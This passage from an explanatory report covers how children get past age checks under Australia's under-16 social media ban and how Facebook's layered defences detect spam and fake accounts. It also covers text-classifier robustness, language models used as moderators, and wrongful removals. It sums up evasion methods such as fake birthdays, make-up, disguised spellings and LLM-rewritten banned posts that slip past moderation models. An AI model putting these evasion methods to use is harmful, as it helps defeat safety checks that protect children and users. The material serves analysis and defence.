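| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
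| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Make-up can explain at most 12% of these cases, and probably fewer, because the survey answer that includes it also covers borrowed identity documents. More often, the check made an ordinary mistake that required no trick by the child. Half of the children had at least one account on a platform that had never asked them for an age check.

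Those children never encountered a face scan, but another classifier may have assessed them without their knowledge. Platforms can estimate a user's age from their activity and ask for proof only if the user seems too young. If the software wrongly classifies a child as an adult, the child never gets a request. A survey of children can't distinguish this mistake from a platform that doesn't check ages.

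Children may also prefer to say that a platform never asked rather than admit that they lied to it. Still, the Newcastle study suggests that many checks required very little. BMJ Group reports that 66% of under-16s using the platforms through their own accounts had encountered some kind of age check. Most commonly, they just had to state their age (24–39%), while 13–27% had uploaded a selfie.

### Fifty accounts and some cheap masks

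A test of the platforms supports what the children said. The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* reports that KJR, a Melbourne firm, opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten restricted platforms, giving the user's age as 16 each time. KJR had earlier run the Australian government's trial of age-check technology. None of the nine platforms asked for proof of age. The tenth, the streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without it.

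Kaye reported for Reuters that every platform rejected users who said they were under 16. A child could therefore get in by giving a false birthday, however accurate the platform's face software was. KJR also noticed that some of its accounts received advertisements for youth banking, which suggests the platforms had registered the declared age.

The test covers only sign-up. People aged 16 are allowed to have accounts, and a platform might later detect a child from the videos they watch or the friends they add. The test can't measure how well that works, because no real child used the dummy accounts.

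After its original trial with more than 1,000 Australians, KJR concluded that age checks could work if platforms chose and installed them carefully. Some advisers warned at the time that the trial hadn't tested real evasion, such as a 14-year-old typing in a false birthday.

In a 2025 test reported by ABC News, cheap masks fooled leading face-check systems. The Age Verification Providers Association argues that a credible liveness check, the usual defence against masks, should also catch a drawn moustache or a video game character. It says a check that misses these would fail certification.

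That is reasonable for the game character, which isn't a live person. It is less convincing for the moustache, because the boy was in front of the camera. To resist make-up, software has to recognise it or estimate the age correctly despite it, and NIST's published tests don't show how well any product does either.

The association also recommends limiting attempts and rechecking existing accounts. Limits would make repeated attempts less useful. One 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that whenever TikTok's software detected that she was too young to broadcast live, it banned her for only ten minutes. Rechecking accounts would reach some children who use another person's login, but would also inconvenience adults who had already passed.

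### Buffer ages and the people they refuse

An operator can reduce the number of children who pass by setting the threshold above the legal limit, at what is called a buffer age. Shops do the same when they ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, with a legal limit of 16, and each person in it has just had a birthday.

| Estimated age required | 15-year-olds accepted | 17-year-olds refused | 20-year-olds refused | 25-year-olds refused |
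|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33% | 33% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 18 | 10% | 67% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 90% | 50% | 2% |

With the best algorithm, a four-year buffer stops nearly all the 15-year-olds but also refuses half of the 20-year-olds. With the median algorithm's error, about 14% of 15-year-olds would still pass a threshold of 20.

Face-scan age checks have improved a lot. In 2014, NIST calculated that catching 98% of people under 21 would mean wrongly refusing 39% of those over 21. In results from May 2026, the best algorithm wrongly accepted only 1.7% of underage people at a threshold of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Another recent algorithm wrongly refused 6.0% of females and 12.8% of males, among the lowest rates so far. At the male rate, a platform with a million eligible male users would still refuse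 128,000 of them.

People the software wrongly refuses need another way to prove their age, usually an identity document. A buffer therefore prevents some errors but reduces privacy, since a passport reveals a name and exact date of birth, while a face estimate need not be stored. One father told Internet Matters that fake websites could collect children's faces and documents and misuse them. Documents also don't stop all evasion, because a child can borrow one.

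The fallback can also fail. RNZ (2026) quotes a person who knew of real 16-year-olds still trying to get TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat to check their ID properly after the ban shut them out. Snapchat has acknowledged "technical limitations" in verifying ages accurately.

Estimating age from behaviour spares most users a face scan or document check. The Age Verification Providers Association suggests monitoring activity to find children who are using an adult's account. But the platform would have to analyse everyone's activity, including that of adults whose age it has no reason to doubt. An adult who shares a tablet with a child could also look like a child to the software.

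### Fines for platforms that don't ask

A better algorithm or a buffer age helps only if the platform asks for a check. Australia's law makes platforms responsible, with fines of up to A$54.6 million and no penalties for children or parents. *Australia has already banned social media for under 16s* (Given, 2026) reports that the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible violations.

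The government also proposed roughly doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand evidence from app stores and age-check companies. Reports differ on what happened next. The Next Web reports that the expanded powers stalled in the Senate, while Reuters, in a story carried by FBC News, says Australia had already doubled the maximum fine.

Britain's regulator Ofcom had issued 16 fines under the Online Safety Act by March 2026, worth nearly £4 million in total. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) reports that age checks are spreading at an unprecedented scale and that Britain is preparing its own social media ban for under-16s.

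Large fines give platforms a reason to check accounts they don't check now, which could remove many more children than better detection of fake moustaches would. The fines could also lead platforms to wrongly refuse more adults. If a platform risks a fine for missing children but loses little by turning adults away, it has good reason to set a high threshold and demand more documents.

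## What platforms report about their own defences

Outsiders can count the accounts a platform lets in but can't see the checks behind each decision. Engineers at Facebook have described that company's checks in some detail. Their descriptions help explain why a trick that fools a content classifier in a test may fail on the platform, and who could still use it.

### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe Facebook's spam defence as four layers, all of which a spammer has to get past.

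| Layer | What Facebook checks | What it mainly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is acting instead of a person | Scripts and bots |
| Access | Whether the account got its permission to post legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like a spammer's | Mass posting, fake engagement |
| Application | Whether the content breaks a rule | Hate speech, nudity, terrorism |

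The automation check comes first because it works against almost any kind of abuse, including abuse by visitors who haven't logged in. It also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many laboratory attacks need. Access comes next because posting requires an account, and fake accounts produce most of the harm on social networks, according to *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020).

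The activity layer relies on spammers needing to post in volume to make money. If a post reaches 200 people and one reader in 50,000 buys something that earns the spammer $20, the post earns 8 cents on average. The spammer then needs 1,250 posts a day to make $100, far more than ordinary users post. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates ordinary users carefully is much harder to detect, but Facebook can tolerate missing a few such spammers because they earn so little.

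The content classifier comes last. If the first three layers work, most of the remaining violations are small in scale and come from real people. Those layers can't stop someone who posts a single disguised insult from their own account, because that person isn't using a bot, a fake account or a spammer's routine. The weaknesses that researchers find in content classifiers matter as much for such posts on Facebook as they do in the laboratory.

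The layers also share information. If the fake-account detector flags an account with too little confidence to justify blocking it, Facebook can limit how fast the account may post. A separate system chooses the response, which might be a ban, a removal, a test that the user is human, or no immediate action. Spammers therefore don't know which layer blocked them, and because responses vary, they can't take the absence of a block as proof that they evaded detection.

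### The contest over time

*Facebook Immune System* (2011), by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, divides the contest between evader and operator into four phases. In the first, "attack", nobody has noticed the evader. In "detect", the operator has noticed and is preparing a response. In "defence", the response works. In "mutate", the evader knows this and is looking for a way round it. The engineers try to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two, until the attack is no longer worthwhile.

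One group of phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers added punctuation, formatting code and pictures. Facebook then used reports from recipients, the senders' IP addresses and the strange formatting as evidence. The phishers could easily change their wording, but they needed a network of other people's computers to change their addresses. Stein and colleagues therefore prefer features that are hard for attackers to change, even if other features would make the classifier more accurate at first.

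Facebook hid some of its responses from attackers to lengthen the defence phase. A suspected phisher could still see their own messages, but the intended victims could not. This makes trial and error much less useful, because a blocked test message appears to have worked.

The engineers also valued speed above accuracy. They would rather respond today with a 2% false positive rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. If those percentages apply to the affected users, the quick response wrongly flags 20 people and the slow one wrongly flags 1,000. In one phishing attack they charted, detection came in the eighth hour, after the attacker had used the first stolen accounts to steal more.

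A malicious program called Koobface got past Facebook's tests for human users by getting many owners of infected computers to solve them. It displayed each test with a warning that the computer would shut down unless the owner solved it.

By March 2011 the system was making 25 billion checks a day. According to SBS, a team of 30 people oversaw it, and it could act without their approval. Stein and colleagues believed it had helped make Facebook the safest place on the internet, but they gave no overall figures for the abuse it missed or the innocent users it blocked.

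### Judging accounts by their connections

Facebook published much better figures for a later system. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) explains how the system finds abusive accounts that earlier checks have missed. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system therefore calculates more than 20,000 features from the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to an account, and from their own connections.

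An attacker could try to control these features by creating a large group of fake accounts that befriend one another. But a group with no outside friends looks suspicious, and if the fake accounts befriend real people, the features also depend on those people's behaviour.

Training such a system takes many labelled examples, and reviewers must look at a lot of information to label each account. Xu and colleagues had human labels for 240,000 accounts. They added more than 30 million labels that took less work to produce, from simple rules, user reports and known attacks, and 90–95% of these labels were correct. A neural network first learned from this larger set to condense the 20,000 features into a few, and a second model then learned from the human labels.

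They tested this on accounts that had already passed the early checks, half of them abusive. At a threshold where 95% of flags were right, the system caught 50% of the abusive accounts. A version without the second stage caught 22%, and a model that used only each account's own behaviour had no threshold at which 95% of its flags were right.

The 50% catch rate doesn't apply to the live site, where only about one account in 20 was abusive. At the same threshold, about half of all flags would be wrong, because there are so many more innocent accounts to flag by mistake. Facebook evidently used a stricter threshold, since reviewers checked the live system's flags for a month and at least 97% were right throughout.

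During that month, 3.8% of accounts on Facebook were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without the system, so it cut the number by 27%. In 2019 Facebook put the reduction at 20%, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019). The 27% estimate is a little high because it is calculated as if nothing else would have caught these accounts. Facebook stops most abusive accounts before this stage. It took down 1.3 billion in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to Xu and colleagues' presentation of the work.

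Before Facebook introduced this system, it had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues saw no sign of adaptation during the month they studied. That is encouraging, but a month is short. The measurement also relies on reviewers recognising abusive accounts, so it would have missed any adaptation that fooled the reviewers too.

Testing a new detector on a few Facebook users can also make it look better than it will after a full launch, because attackers lose little in the trial and have no reason to change their methods. Facebook sometimes leaves a random sample of flagged accounts alone to see whether they turn abusive, which gives a better measure of accuracy but allows some abuse to continue.

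The system used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but removing abusive accounts saved more than that. The system also cut the human review needed to find such accounts by 15–20%.

The system had removed hundreds of millions of accounts in just over two years, and at that scale even a very accurate system makes many mistakes. If the total was 200 million and 98% of the removals were right, four million people wrongly lost an account, at least until they passed a further check or asked for a human review. Many fake accounts claim to be young, so Xu and colleagues had removed age, gender and country from the features to keep the model from treating innocent young people as suspicious. They found no significant differences between groups in their data, but warned that retraining could produce some.

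### Reading misspelled words

Features based on connections don't help with the content of a message from an ordinary account, so operators have to make the text classifier itself harder to fool. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues at Google did this in *RETVec* (2023) by changing how software turns words into numbers.

Like Jigsaw's newer model for Perspective, RETVec doesn't depend on a fixed vocabulary. A small neural network converts the characters of each word into 256 numbers. Its designers trained it on pairs of words so that a word and its misspelled versions get similar numbers. The classifier therefore receives nearly the same input whether or not the sender has disguised the word.

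Bursztein and colleagues report that classifiers using RETVec resisted typos and character-level attacks significantly better than those using other encodings, while remaining competitive on ordinary text in many languages. RETVec also takes little compute to run because its network is small.

However, RETVec does not defend against correctly spelled substitutes. "Grape" in place of "rape" is an ordinary word, and an encoding that made the two more alike would make a classifier more likely to flag harmless text about grapes. RETVec also doesn't help when someone pads a message with friendly words, because those words are spelled correctly.

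### Language models as moderators

Large language models can use the rest of a sentence to guess what a substitute term means, and platforms are using them for more of their content moderation. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), many of the people who helped train such models now look likely to lose their jobs to them.

With fewer human reviewers, platforms could find it harder to notice evasion. Xu and colleagues relied on people to label 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, and could not have estimated how many abusive accounts remained without those labels. If a platform uses one language model to moderate posts and a similar one to check the results, a disguised post that gets past the first may well get past the second. In the tests by Jian and colleagues, about half of the rewritten posts that got past one leading model also got past another.

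Automation benefits the reviewers who keep their jobs. York and McSherry (2026) point out in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part analysis for EFF, that it can spare people from looking at horrific material, work that is often poorly paid and very harmful to their mental health. They add that people who label such material to train the models face much the same problem.

### How companies rank the risk

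Most companies that use machine learning do much less about evasion than Facebook. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys:

| Survey | Who took part | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 28 companies | Most didn't know how to respond to attacks, and worried mainly about poisoning |
| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | Machine-learning developers | Many had never thought about securing their models |
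| Bieringer and colleagues, 2022 | Machine-learning developers | Most lacked the understanding to secure their systems, and a third felt insecure about attacks |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | Hundreds of practitioners | The general view of countermeasures was "Why do so?" |

Only six of Kumar's 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models, which resist adversarial examples. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. This may be Kumar's survey, since 25 of 28 is 89%, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

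These answers could reflect ignorance or good judgement. A company that uses a classifier to sort its own product photographs has nobody trying to fool it. Anderson, who tested the security of Microsoft's AI systems, found that ordinary measures such as access controls still did the most to protect them. A predicted wave of attacks has also not arrived so far. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner expected 30% of cyberattacks to involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues found few such incidents on record that year.

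People try to fool security companies' classifiers every day, but some of these companies also give adversarial examples low priority. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos asked why he should prioritise them when so many attacks that were more common already got past detectors. He bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues think that Berlin and the researchers he was arguing with were both right, because he meant mass attacks and the researchers meant subtle ones. The crude phishing pages described earlier fit his view, but they don't rule out subtler attacks.

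### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. They compare the errors that such a model prevents with the ones it adds. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if

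*z* < *Ap*.

For a model that is 95% accurate and is attacked in 1% of its inputs, this allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues add that adversarial training, the usual way to make a model robust, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A bank can often recover money that it lent to an honest customer by mistake, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an error on an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives

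*z* < *Apk* / (1 − *p* + *pk*).

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy that would still be worthwhile for a 95% accurate model, before counting the cost of training.

| Share of inputs from attackers | Equal costs | Attack errors cost 10 times as much | Attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 48 points |

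The best-defended model in the RobustBench ranking lost 1.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. A loss of that size on a similar task would be too much in three of these six cases and easily worthwhile in the other three. The benefit is smaller in practice, because attacks still fooled the model on about a fifth of the images it otherwise classified correctly.

Raff and colleagues argue more convincingly that operators have cheaper ways to reduce the number of attacks. They can require a payment card or other proof of identity before anyone may use the classifier, which makes each new account expensive. If they retrain the classifier regularly, an attack may stop working before it has recovered its cost. By carefully labelling a random sample of inputs, they can also measure how common attacks are, and the whole calculation depends on that number.

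Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that such measures would have been enough in most of them. For instance, requiring people to register in person would have made it much harder for fraudsters to fool a Chinese tax office's face check. Another attack used a substitute model and transfer against the email filter of the security company Proofpoint, but left the other parts of the company's detection system intact.

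The antivirus company Cylance sold a detector that let malicious files through when they also contained text it associated with trusted software, much as innocent words once got spam past filters. Anyone could buy the product and study it on their own computer, so the company couldn't limit queries or keep the model secret. Raff and colleagues regard a more robust model as one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

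Many researchers argue that a defence should work against the strongest possible attacker, since nobody can rule out facing one. One reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues thought it reasonable to design for attackers who can only send queries, but not to rely on those attackers being ignorant of the defence.

Raff and colleagues partly agree. They expect adversarial examples to eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, and they want every company to include robust models in its long-term plans. The disagreement is therefore about timing, and AI may make this happen sooner. Berlin argued that engineering is the expensive part of an attack, but commercial AI models wrote all the code for the number-plate attachment described earlier, and language models rewrote banned posts without a person thinking up each disguise. Operators that rely on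 attacks being rare should keep measuring how often they occur.

### Wrongful removals and unexplained decisions

Some of these defences also delete ordinary users' posts. According to EFF's analysis, which cites documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deleted posts were nonviolent, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from the site.

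The figure is several years old, but it shows that a platform's overall accuracy can be high while its accuracy in one language is low. Meta recently estimated that about 91% of its removals on Facebook are correct. Suppose 5% of a platform's removals are in one language and only 23% of those are correct. If 95% of the rest are correct, the overall figure is still 91%.

York and McSherry report that platforms still moderate Arabic excessively, and that the processes for getting a post restored have almost stopped working. Classifiers do even worse in languages with less training data. Companies have hired few speakers of Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili to label examples, so the labels contain errors. Platforms have also repeatedly classified LGBTQ+ posts as sexually explicit. When they remove videos of war crimes, investigators may lose evidence without knowing it existed.

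Some methods that frustrate evaders make these mistakes harder to correct. If Facebook's system wrongly flags an honest user for phishing and hides their messages, the user still sees the messages and may think that friends are ignoring them, so they don't know there is a decision to appeal. Even a platform that wants to explain its decisions may be unable to, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they find it difficult to understand why their system makes the decisions it does.

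York and McSherry recommend that platforms disclose when they use automation, check their systems regularly for bias, and let users appeal to a human moderator who decides promptly. They also ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation. An honest user may need only one appeal. An evader could also use appeals to learn what gets through, but they are a poor way to run thousands of tests because each one takes time and draws a person's attention to the account.

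Platforms are harder to hold to such standards when they decide what outsiders see. They have often refused to give details of their automated moderation or made misleading statements about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Facebook's engineers published the 27% reduction in abusive accounts, while the 77% figure for Arabic came from a leak. Users would learn far more from error rates for each language than from a single average, and publishing them would help evaders very little.
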